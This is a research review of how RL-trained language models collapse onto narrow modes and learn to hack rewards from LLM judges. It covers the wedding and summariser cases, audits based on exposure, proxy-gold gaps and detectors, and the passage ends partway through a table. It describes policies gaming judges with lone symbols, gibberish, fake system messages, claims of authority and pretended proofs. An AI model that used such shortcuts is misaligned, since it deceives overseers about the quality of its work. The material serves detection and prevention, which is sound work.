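A pass-or-fail reward gives every accepted text the same score, so it doesn't favour any of them. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) shows in a simplified model that training can still settle on one. If one kind of correct answer starts out more common than any other, the updates favour it until it displaces the rest. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes collapse to the objective of maximising average reward, which a KL penalty can oppose but not remove. For graded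 scores, that objective is enough to explain collapse. For tied scores, the explanation based on training updates seems more convincing, because any mixture of accepted texts satisfies the objective.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that variety kept falling without the penalty, while a reasonably capable model trained with it kept some variety but had a lower training score. How well the penalty protects variety depends on what the starting model already writes. *ARMOR* (2026) found that a policy can keep a low penalty and still lose many of the kinds of text it started with.

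### The wedding parties

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a late 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, recounts an anecdote from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI. The OpenAI team had accidentally over-trained a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the model's continuation ended up at a wedding party. The move to the wedding usually made sense within the story, but at least once the model wrote a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding.

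This account is second-hand, and the post introduces it with the words "something like this". Nobody has published samples or counts, or reported the value of β or the number of training steps. Christiano said that the team had tried only prompts from a fiction dataset, and that as far as he knew OpenAI hadn't looked into it further. The anecdote shows that this kind of outcome is plausible, but not how often it happens or how much training it takes.

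If the account is accurate, it fits the formula well. Weddings are common in fiction and nearly always cheerful, so they have a fair starting probability and a very high score. The sentiment model was presumably right that a wedding is a happy event, so this is an omission, like the author's note. Here, though, the habit was in the model itself and did not depend on a filter.

The post suggests that the section break might be power-seeking, since a break frees the model from the constraints of the earlier text. It predicts that breaks will be more frequent where the story has no short, natural route to a wedding. But the same prediction follows from the formula for π*, without assuming that the model seeks power. If a smooth transition and a section break lead to equally high scores, training preserves their relative probabilities from the starting model. After a funeral or a sea battle,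 a smooth transition to a wedding is improbable, so breaks make up a larger share of the high-scoring continuations.

### The over-optimised summariser

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes an earlier case from OpenAI, with published samples. The researchers trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then used it to train a language model to write summaries. To test how far they could optimize against an early version of the reward model, they trained a series of policies with progressively weaker KL penalties and asked labellers to compare the results with summaries by the original posters. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, the summaries got worse even though the predicted preference kept rising, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences.

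The paper prints eight summaries from a policy at a KL divergence of about 250. Their subjects include gymnastics, a broken fridge and a secretive girlfriend, yet all eight follow one template. Somebody "stubbornly" does something despite a reasonable compromise (with three question marks), this is "negatively effecting" some part of life "thoghtwise", and the writer wants change "pls". The same misspellings recur across the summaries. The researchers note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts, so the policy was still responding to the prompt.

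A divergence of 250 is far beyond what selection can reach in practice. In the same paper, best-of-n was run with n up to 2,048, which gives a divergence of at most 6.6 nats. The starting model would almost never write these summaries, so no practical number of samples would have turned one up. Unlike the author's note, this template developed step by step during training.

The template also differs from the wedding parties in the type of gap, because it reflects an error by the reward model. The model's task was to predict which summary people would prefer, which covers most of what the designers wanted, and it predicted wrongly. Tests on a later reward model of the same size hint at part of the cause. Researchers added "What should I do?" to good summaries of posts from a forum that is not for seeking advice, and the reward model scored the altered version higher about two times in three.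 A policy trained against a model with that bias could well learn to end every summary with a plea for help, although nobody has tested the connection directly.

### The dispute over mode collapse

A *mode* is a peak in a distribution, a kind of output that is more probable than its neighbours. *Mode collapse* happens when a model that used to produce many kinds of output starts producing only one or a few. Researchers agree that trained models lose variety, but disagree about whether this needs any explanation beyond the fact that training rewards some outputs and not others.

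*Mysteries of mode collapse* argued that further training can make a model's output less varied. Most of its evidence came from text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that was publicly available at the time. Asked "Are bugs real?", the model gave almost the same evasive answer each time. Asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured a few, such as 97. When someone edited an answer halfway through, the model often returned to nearly the same ending. The post called such endings attractors and reported none in the base model.

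The post also describes raising the *temperature*, a setting that flattens the probabilities of the next word. At 1.4 little changed. At 1.9 the output soon became nonsense, but until then the stock answer remained the most likely one. The post concludes that the model's original probabilities had not simply been sharpened.

The post had blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, but several credible sources then said that text-davinci-002 had not been trained that way, and the author added a correction. The observations still stand, but they aren't evidence of what optimising a reward does. For that evidence, the correction relies on the wedding parties and the summariser. Critics replied that a loss of variety was an intended result of this kind of training, that most of the differences already appear after ordinary fine-tuning on human-written examples, and that the post's larger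 claims rested on selected cases.

The formula for π* supports the critics' view of temperature. Raising the temperature reduces all differences in probability by the same proportion, whether they come from the reward or from the model's knowledge of grammar and plot. Training on a reward multiplies each text's probability by exp(score/β). Undoing this means dividing by the same factor, which requires knowing each text's score. One would therefore expect that raising the temperature would fail to restore variety after simple optimisation.

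*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a more recent paper, gives firmer numbers for the random choices. When the prompt called for an even spread over several options, instruction-tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts the gap between options exceeded 14 nats, or odds of over a million to one. Doubling the temperature would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one. The paper traces the effect to post-training for instruction following, a broader category than reinforcement learning. This finding agrees with the correction to the earlier post.

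Part of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) proposes that shifting probability from failed outputs to successful ones should count as learning, and that only narrowing among valid, distinct solutions should count as collapse. By that definition, a plain filter never causes collapse, because it preserves the relative probabilities of everything it accepts, even if half of what it accepts is author's notes. The genre shift and the loss of variety can each occur without the other.

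Optimisation explains why a model's outputs are narrow on the prompts used in training, and it is enough to explain the weddings if those prompts were all fiction. It does not by itself explain why a model would keep choosing 97 when asked for a random number, since it is unlikely that anyone rewarded that choice. The formula covers only texts that received a score. How a habit spreads to prompts outside training depends on how the network generalises, and the post's question about that is still open.

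## Predicting before training which shortcut a model will find

A flaw in a judge affects training only if the policy writes text that exploits it, no matter how bad the flaw looks in a test of the judge.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using a small language model as a judge to catch correct answers that a rule-based check had missed. Fine-tuning the judge on verification raised the share of correct answers it recognised in a difficult test set from 49% to 62%, and the answers it accepted were more often correct. But after about 450 training iterations, the model being trained began to exploit the fine-tuned judge, mostly by writing a single symbol or a long stretch of gibberish. Its reward rose sharply while its scores from GPT-4o, an independent grader, fell. The original judge was never exploited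 in training, although it also accepted meaningless symbols in 24% of tests, compared with 30% for the fine-tuned one. Huang and colleagues guessed that the models they trained weren't strong enough to exploit it.

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the research group EleutherAI, describes a similar experience with about 750 programming problems that had 26 kinds of deliberately exploitable checker. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit the checkers very slowly or not at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Lack of ability doesn't seem to be the whole reason. After fine-tuning on other exploits, a larger Qwen 3 model and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the exploits they hadn't been trained on when told to look. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in under 5%.

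### Propensity, false-positive rate and exposure

*Propensity* is how often the starting model produces a given kind of output before training. The *false-positive rate* is the share of cases in which the judge accepts a given kind of wrong output as correct. Multiplying the two gives the *exposure* of that kind of output, usually stated as the expected number of rewarded outputs per training step:

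exposure = outputs per step × propensity × false-positive rate.

Suppose a policy writes 256 outputs a step. It makes an unsupported claim of authority in 2% of them, and the judge accepts 61% of these claims, so the exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.61 = 3.1 rewarded outputs a step. The policy falsely claims to have a proof in another 0.5%, and the judge accepts 90% of those, so that exposure is 256 × 0.005 × 0.90 = 1.2. Training therefore reinforces the claim of authority first, although the false claim of proof would look like the bigger problem in a test of the judge alone.

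Unlike a filter, reinforcement learning changes the propensity with each update, so exposure gives only the initial rate of reward.

### A test with seeded patterns

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether exposure can predict the first flaw a policy exploits. Their policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which they trained on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Seven language models took turns as the judge, whose verdict was the only reward. A rule-based gold checker, hidden from the policy, compared each final answer with the correct one. It agreed with a hand check on 195 of 200 outputs.

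Lyu and colleagues looked for 14 types of empty answer, including lone symbols, gibberish, claims of authority, fake proofs, fake system messages and openings that promise reasoning but give none. Thirteen types came from Huang and colleagues. The reasoning openings came from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which also reports that punctuation-only answers fooled GPT-4o in up to 35% of tests. For each type, Lyu and colleagues chose one typical text and measured how often each judge accepted it on 471 problems. They tested exact texts because a judge's acceptance rate for one text could differ from the average for its type by up to 67 percentage points.

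Only 19 of 174,760 responses sampled from the unmodified policy belonged to any of the 14 types, so the researchers seeded the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by empty ones. They made three versions of the policy, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. This changed the propensities but not the judges' false-positive rates, so the experiment could separate the two factors. Before training, the researchers measured the actual propensities using 4,000 samples from each version for each set of problems, and recorded the exposures.

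The researchers then trained the policies with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each output's reward with the rewards of other outputs to the same prompt. Each run had 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step, eight outputs per prompt, and no KL penalty. Every ten steps, they tested the policy on 200 outputs. They counted a pattern as exploited if its share of wrong but accepted answers was at least five percentage points above the starting level in two consecutive tests.

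Of the 36 main runs, 24 used four core judges, half on hard problems and half on easy ones. Nine tested three other judges on hard problems, and three were controls without seeded patterns. The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of these runs and the highest propensity in 2. In 5, it ranked highest on neither factor.

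Exposure has a smaller advantage over false-positive rate for predicting only which patterns a policy will exploit at some point. In the core runs, exposure ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one in 97.4% of comparisons, and false-positive rate alone did so in 93.7%. Someone who can't sample the policy can therefore still learn a good deal from testing the judge. The corresponding figure for the judge's overall accuracy was 37.9%, worse than guessing, though this compares only four judges.

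Two of the core judges, one fine-tuned and one original, were the pair from Huang and colleagues' puzzle. When the same three starting policies were trained against each judge, they exploited the fine-tuned one every time and the original once. The fine-tuned judge accepted the chosen symbol on 63% of problems and the original accepted it on 13%, a much larger difference than in Huang and colleagues' averages for symbols. Exposure could therefore explain the puzzle without relying on the policy's strength, but Huang and colleagues' runs used a different policy, so these results can't establish what happened there.

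Policies also exploited patterns with higher exposure earlier. The step at which the first exploited pattern appeared was roughly 281 divided by the pattern's exposure, or about step 90 for an exposure of 3.1. By then the policy had usually collected between 234 and 804 rewarded examples. In the main runs, no policy exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92. That cut-off, set on the core judges, correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of the nine runs with the other judges.

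### Smaller amounts of seeding

Empty answers made up a large share of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, about a quarter, so Lyu and colleagues added six runs with only two seeded patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs for which exposure gave a different prediction from either propensity or false-positive rate. In the table, each exposure is 256 times the product of the two percentages shown.

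| First exploited pattern | Other seeded pattern | Predicted step (90% range) | Actual step | Other pattern exploited later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority: 2.13% × 61%, exposure 3.33 | Pretended proof: 0.59% × 90%, exposure 1.35 | 82 (44–153) | 60 | no |
| Claim of authority: 2.16% × 61%, exposure 3.37 | Pretended proof: 0.39% × 90%, exposure 0.89 | 81 (43–151) | 50 | step 70 |
| Lone symbol: 2.46% × 69%, exposure 4.33 | Reasoning opening: 0.66% × 86%, exposure 1.46 | 62 (33–117) | 40 | step 50 |
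| Lone symbol: 2.58% × 69%, exposure 4.55 | Reasoning opening: 0.56% × 86%, exposure 1.24 | 59 (32–111) | 40 | step 170 |
| Pretended proof: 1.40% × 90%, exposure 3.23 | Fake system message: 1.87% × 30%, exposure 1.43 | 84 (45–158) | 60 | no |
| Pretended proof: 1.59% × 90%, exposure 3.66 | Fake system message: 2.02% × 30%, exposure 1.55 | 74 (40–139) | 50 | no |

Exposure correctly predicted the first pattern in all six runs. False-positive rate alone would have given the wrong prediction in the top four runs, and propensity alone would have in the bottom two. Every pattern appeared within its predicted range, but the ranges are wide and every pattern appeared early in its range.

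The researchers trained only policies for which the highest exposure was at least 1.3 times the next highest and the prediction held up in at least 90% of simulated repeats of the measurements. They dropped another pair of patterns because its prediction held up in only 55% to 66% of repeats. The six runs therefore support exposure as a predictor when the difference is clear, but they provide little evidence about near-ties.

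### Blocked patterns and later takeovers

Lyu and colleagues also repeated four of the core runs with one pattern masked. To imitate a patched judge, a rule rejected that pattern whatever the judge's verdict. They chose cases where exposure and false-positive rate predicted that the policy would exploit different patterns. Exposure was right in three of the four runs and false-positive rate in none. In two runs, they masked the pattern the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same pattern as in the original run. In the other two, they masked the pattern the policy had originally exploited. The policy then exploited a different one, starting only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.

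The failed prediction was that the policy would exploit a fake system message. The judge accepted this message 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of the starting policy's ordinary outputs, so the message had almost no advantage. The policy instead exploited claims of authority, which ranked third by exposure.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO as a kind of natural selection, in which a type of output becomes more common if its average reward is above the group's average and less common if it is below. In the paper's model, a type that starts with zero probability can never appear.

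This also explains the later takeovers in the table. At the start of those runs, the judge accepted about 21% of outputs, so claims of authority, accepted 61% of the time, and pretended proofs, accepted 90% of the time, could both become more common. Once claims of authority filled most of each group, the average acceptance rate approached 61%, and only a pattern the judge accepted more often could still grow. In three of the first four runs, the other pattern had replaced the initially dominant one by step 300. The exception was the first run, where the policy had already stopped writing pretended proofs, so there were none to reinforce. Across all the experiments, six runs had a later takeover, and each time the new pattern had the higher false-positive rate. Exposure at the start predicts which pattern dominates first, but not which one the policy will end up with.

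A judge can be accurate on average and still accept one particular kind of wrong answer most of the time. The simplest form of Rad and colleagues' theory ignores this, because it assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass. It predicts that wrong answers as a whole will disappear if the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested this with naturally occurring gaps in software tests and found that training did not amplify the wrong answers that passed. But in Lyu and colleagues' work, the policy exploited the judges even though they had a balanced accuracy of at least 93% on its own answers. A lone symbol, which works on every problem, is probably also easier to learn than correct answers.

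### Why hard prompts matter

In the main runs, exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Easy problems were those it had solved five to seven times. Of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set, 7 pairs had exploitation only on the hard set, and no pair had it only on the easy set. Even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread on easy problems.

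Part of the reason is the way GRPO calculates the *advantage*, the number that determines how strongly an update favours or discourages an output. The algorithm takes the output's reward, subtracts the average for its group and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and the judge accepts a share q of eight outputs. The average is q and the standard deviation is √(8q(1−q)/7), so a rewarded output has the advantage

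(1 − q) / √(8q(1−q)/7) = √(7(1−q)/(8q)).

If the judge accepts one of the eight outputs, that output's advantage is about 2.5. If it accepts six, each accepted output has an advantage of 0.54. An empty answer that is the only output to pass on a hard problem therefore has more than four times the effect of one that passes alongside five others. In the first ten steps of the runs with vulnerable judges, the average acceptance rates were about 19–23% on hard problems and 61–67% on easy ones, so a rewarded output had about 2.6 times as much effect on the hard problems.

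Rejected outputs get a negative advantage, which matters even more on easy problems. A pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time does well when the average is 21%, but slightly badly when the average is 64%. It may collect many rewards on easy problems and still not grow. Lyu and colleagues allow for this with a second score,

propensity × (false-positive rate − q) / √(q(1−q)),

where q is now the acceptance rate for the starting policy's outputs. In the core runs, this score ranked exploited patterns above unexploited ones in 99.3% of comparisons, against 97.4% for exposure. It also missed the fourth masked run.

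*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to the hardest and easiest prompts. Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out that division, wouldn't solve the problem here. By Lyu and colleagues' figures, a rewarded output would still be worth about 2.2 times as much on hard problems, because most of the difference comes from subtracting the group average.

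Difficulty may also affect how likely a model is to take a shortcut. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on versions of Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle with built-in ways to cheat. Without any further training, most of the models cheated more as the puzzles became harder. However, Lyu and colleagues' hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference between their runs.

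### What a starting measurement leaves out

Exposure is useful for comparing patterns within one training run, but less useful for comparing runs with different settings. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found this in *SimHack*, using 325 runs on programming problems. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the outputs exploited the checker. A policy that hacked more often before training sometimes took longer to reach that point. Even with the same starting policy, the onset varied with the learning rate, the number of outputs per prompt and the order of the problems. It came earlier with more outputs per prompt, and ordering the problems from easy to hard made hacking worse.

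Deng and colleagues built a simulator to predict the onset by tracking how likely the policy is to solve, exploit or fail each problem. They fitted it to ten runs of a small model and used it to predict runs of a larger one. The simulator's predictions of the median onset were typically off by 11%, compared with 24% for an estimate based on five actual runs of the larger model. The method requires some completed training runs on the same problems, whereas measuring exposure requires none.

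The nearest test on open-ended text is in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026). They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to follow instructions or answer health questions, with an LLM judge scoring its answers against a rubric (a list of written criteria). They then added a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as certain words, a fixed format, blessings or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. They suspect the feature was too rare in the other two for the model to find in time.

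In the six settings where the model learned to exploit a feature, exploitation began between step 68 and step 478. It tended to start sooner if the feature appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones early in training. Self-praise appeared more often in bad answers, and its exploitation took more than 450 steps to begin on both tasks. A feature that often accompanies good writing gets reinforced along with it, so measuring only how often the feature appears in wrong outputs may understate the risk.

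### An audit before training

These results suggest the following audit, in order:

1. List the candidate output types. They can come from published attacks on judges, from odd outputs that the model has already produced and from parts of the goal that the labelling instructions leave out. A type that isn't on the list won't get a score.

2. Measure acceptance. Collect examples of each type that fail the goal and run them through the judge with exactly the prompt and settings planned for training. Several hundred cases per type would match Lyu and colleagues' test. The results should be separate for each common wording, since an average over a whole type can hide a wording that nearly always passes.

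3. Sample the starting model. This has to come after any fine-tuning, because a little contaminated data can change the propensities. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only 1.2% of about 15,600 fine-tuning examples showed reward hacking, but they had a large effect on later reinforcement learning. The samples should come from the training prompts, with the hard ones counted separately.

4. Rank by exposure. Multiply propensity by false-positive rate, and check whether the judge accepts the type more often than the model's average output on the same prompts. Types with similar exposures should all count as likely candidates. The ranking is more informative if the designers write it down before training begins.

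5. Recheck during training. Repeat the sampling as part of normal monitoring, and keep watching types with low exposure but very high acceptance. In one of Lyu and colleagues' runs, such a pattern took off ten steps after the first.

Sampling can't find very rare behaviour. If a type doesn't appear in 4,000 samples, its propensity is probably below 0.075%, so its exposure at 256 outputs a step is at most 0.19. That was too low to lead to exploitation in Lyu and colleagues' runs, but it might be enough in a much longer run.

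EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes a method for estimating how often a model will use rare exploits. The researchers began the model's response with a few words of reasoning that made an exploit more likely, then corrected for how improbable those words were. At the first checkpoint, the estimated exploit rate was about 3 in a billion, while direct sampling found about 3 in 10,000. Most early exploits contained no reasoning about cheating, so the method missed them. The trend in its estimates did predict which exploits would become common, but the test was mainly whether it could distinguish a model trained on exploits from models that weren't.

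### How far the evidence reaches

Lyu and colleagues' evidence comes from one small model giving short answers to mathematics problems. The 33 seeded main runs started from only three versions of that model, so they are not 33 independent tests. The researchers created the propensities by seeding, which may not resemble how such habits arise naturally. The runs had no KL penalty, and adding one might slow a rare pattern enough to change the order.

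The unseeded controls showed no exploitation within 300 steps. This fits the theory, since the natural exposure of all 14 patterns together would have been below 0.03 rewarded outputs per step even if the judge had accepted every pattern. But at close to that rate, a run of 10,000 steps could produce nearly 300 rewarded outputs, which is within the range that preceded exploitation in the seeded runs. It is unknown whether rewards spread this thinly would have the same effect.

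Applying the audit to genres of prose is an extrapolation. For a story generator, the candidate types might include author's notes, disclaimers, section breaks and sudden changes of scene. An author's note that passed the classifier without continuing the story would count as a false positive, even though an injury classifier correctly labels it harmless. If the classifier gave a graded score, the audit would have to use average reward instead of acceptance rate. Propensity would also have to be measured for each scene, because a note may be a likely continuation of some scenes but not others.

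The calculation for hard prompts suggests looking for shortcuts there first. Redwood's filter accepted about three quarters of ordinary continuations, so if someone trained a generator on that classifier with GRPO, an accepted note would have an advantage of about 0.54 in a typical group of eight. In a scene so violent that the note was the only one of the eight continuations to pass, its advantage would be about 2.5, and training would reinforce it much more strongly.

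## Detecting a shortcut and tracing it to the reward

An audit before training covers only the kinds of output on its list. To catch the others, designers can grade outputs during training with both the training score and a *gold judge*, a stronger or independent grader that the training algorithm never uses. If both scores rise, the text is probably getting better. If the training score keeps rising while the gold score levels off or falls, the policy is probably hacking the reward.

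### Two judges for the same answers

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, ran this check throughout training. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to answer medical and science questions. An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared each answer with a rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it marked as met. Every 20 steps, the researchers tested the policy on questions from a different source. Both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another developer, graded these answers. Claude costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so the researchers could afford it for periodic tests but not for every answer in training.

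The *proxy-gold gap* is the training judge's average score minus the gold judge's average score on the same outputs. The *overclaim fraction* is the share of all criteria that the training judge marks as met and the gold judge rejects. Suppose ten answers have ten equally weighted criteria each. The training judge accepts 70 of the 100 criteria, and the gold judge accepts 35 of those 70 plus 3 others. The gap is 70 − 38 = 32 points and the overclaim fraction is 35%. The gap is smaller because the 3 criteria that only the gold judge accepted offset 3 of the overclaims. If the training judge wrongly accepted 20 criteria and wrongly rejected another 20, the gap would be zero but the overclaim fraction would be 20%, so both measures are worth tracking. In Yang and colleagues' breakdown by criterion, nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes were overclaims.

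In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the score from GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, kept rising to 72%. The gap between the scores grew from 29 to 44 points. The table gives Yang and colleagues' figures for all six ordinary runs, in per cent, with the gap in points.

| Run | Best gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 | Average gap, steps 400–600 | Average training reward, steps 400–600 |
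|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 | 98.0 |
| Medical, 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 46.9 | 96.9 |
| Medical, 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.0 | 97.2 |
| Science, 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 | 94.8 |
| Science, 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 46.6 | 96.2 |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 48.1 | 92.7 |

The best score is the highest of about 30 noisy measurements, so it slightly overstates performance. Each row also comes from a single run. Noise could account for part of the 3-to-5-point drops on medical questions, but it could hardly explain the 16-to-22-point drops on science. Late in training, the largest model's answers consisted mostly of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and all of its science answers reached the length limit.

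### Why a gold judge is not ground truth

A gold judge is also a proxy, and it may be stricter than the training judge. That alone would produce a large gap between their scores without any reward hacking, so Yang and colleagues interpret only how the gap changes during training, not its size. If the gold judge always scores ten points too low, its whole curve shifts down by ten points, but this can't make the curve fall while the training judge's curve rises.

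The argument fails if the gold judge's mistakes change as the policy changes. For instance, a judge that unfairly penalizes lists would give lower scores as the policy wrote more of them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the curves can't rule this out, so they also examined the disputed criteria and the text of the answers.

The opposite mistake is harder to notice, because if the same shortcut fools both judges, their scores rise together and no gap appears. Even GPT-4o, the independent grader that Huang and colleagues used, sometimes accepts answers that contain only punctuation. A gold judge that grades with the same rubric also can't detect failures to meet a part of the goal that the rubric leaves out.

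A cheaper check uses two reward models instead of a stronger judge. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers split human preference data in half and trained one reward model on each half. They trained the policy against one model and used the other as a test. After about 150,000 training samples, higher scores from the first model no longer meant higher scores from the second. This method can detect faults that only one model has, but the labels in both halves follow the same instructions, so both models are likely to miss anything the instructions left out.

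### The over-optimisation curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this rise and fall in detail. They needed too many measurements to pay human graders, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of texts, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its labels. They then optimised a language model against each small model and recorded the large model's score as the gold reward.

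Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and set the starting model's gold reward at zero. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b ln d).

The constant a sets the early rate of improvement, and b sets how soon the proxy's faults outweigh the improvement. Both depend on the method and the reward model.

For best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, where the slope a − 2bd is zero. The reward falls back to zero at d = 5, so by then selection has produced no net gain. These points correspond to KL divergences of 6.25 and 25 nats, or, by the usual expression for best-of-n, to n of about 1,400 and about 200 billion. Gao and colleagues tested n only up to 60,000, or about 10 nats, so the return to zero in this example is an extrapolation far beyond their data.

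The best-of-n curve always returns to zero at twice the distance of its peak. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e<sup>a/b − 1</sup> and the zero is at d = e<sup>a/b</sup>, about 2.7 times as far, so the decline is more gradual. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* had already found the same rise and fall with human judges, but with far fewer measurements.

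*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. Its gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the one in the dataset. The paper also reports that smaller models, and models held closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length, so these features are worth checking early.

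Gao and colleagues also explain why a widening gap is weaker evidence than a falling gold score. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent random noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. If both are normally distributed,

expected gain in quality = gain in proxy × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If true quality and the proxy's noise have equal variances, only half of each gain in the proxy score reflects better text, so the gap between the proxy and gold scores widens steadily even as the text improves. This kind of noise can't make quality fall, so a falling gold score needs another explanation, such as a consistent fault in the proxy that the policy exploits.

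KL divergence is a poor warning sign by comparison because, as Gao and colleagues point out, a small but well-targeted change can greatly alter behaviour. Policy size made little difference in their tests, where models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same divergence and had nearly equal proxy-gold gaps.

### What a weak judge accepts

A gold judge can also help identify which mistakes the training judge makes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 12,500 medical or 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Their gold judge was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel's members scored 79 to 81 for agreement with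 human experts, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Human graders agree with one another about as closely.

Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both. Mahmoud and colleagues defined an *exploitation rate* to track changes during training. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the previous checkpoint, 25 iterations earlier, and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected.

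With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical prompts and between 19% and 28% on science prompts, with no upward trend. Two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise under the weak judge on medical prompts. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

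The starting figure of 39% looks surprisingly high, since GPT-4o-mini had wrongly accepted only about 10% of all medical criteria before training. This is probably partly because criteria whose verdicts have just changed are often borderline or judged inconsistently. The rise during training is therefore better evidence of exploitation than the starting level.

The researchers collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four runs, had GPT-5.4 describe the reason for each mistake in a sentence, and grouped the descriptions. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. For example, an answer that recommends stopping a drug without giving a reason might get full credit for "recommends stopping the drug and explains why". In another 35% of cases, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the other 29%, the answer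 was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. A policy could benefit from all three weaknesses at once by mentioning every likely topic without being precise about any. Such an answer looks reasonable at a glance, unlike a lone symbol or a line of gibberish.

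Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a check that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions, sampled ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and calculated how much less probable those answers were under the policy without the rubric. A small difference means the policy already writes much as it would with the rubric. Within each run, this measure followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and the two reached their best values within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's score peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so nobody watching it would have had a reason to stop training early. But the probability measure depends on the rubric, so a policy that had fully learned an incomplete rubric would still score well.

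### Dating the start of a shortcut

Wang and colleagues added a bonus for one irrelevant feature to a rubric score, so they knew which shortcut to look for and could date its appearance. They tracked the average difference between the reward with and without the bonus, and the share of high-scoring outputs that had the feature. They defined the onset as the first step at which both measures had passed their thresholds. Because any threshold is partly arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs and used the most common onset.

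They then tested whether a detector could find when the shortcut began from the training logs alone. Their own detector is a language-model agent that can read samples, search for patterns and run calculations. It had access to the prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores, but not to the bonus. The agent compares early outputs with late ones, proposes a shortcut and counts how often it appears. It then narrows down when the shortcut began and reads high-scoring samples to confirm. The table compares its estimates with those of a fixed monitor, which examines each step separately.

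| Task and rewarded feature | Onset (range across thresholds) | Agent's estimate | Fixed monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, certain words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
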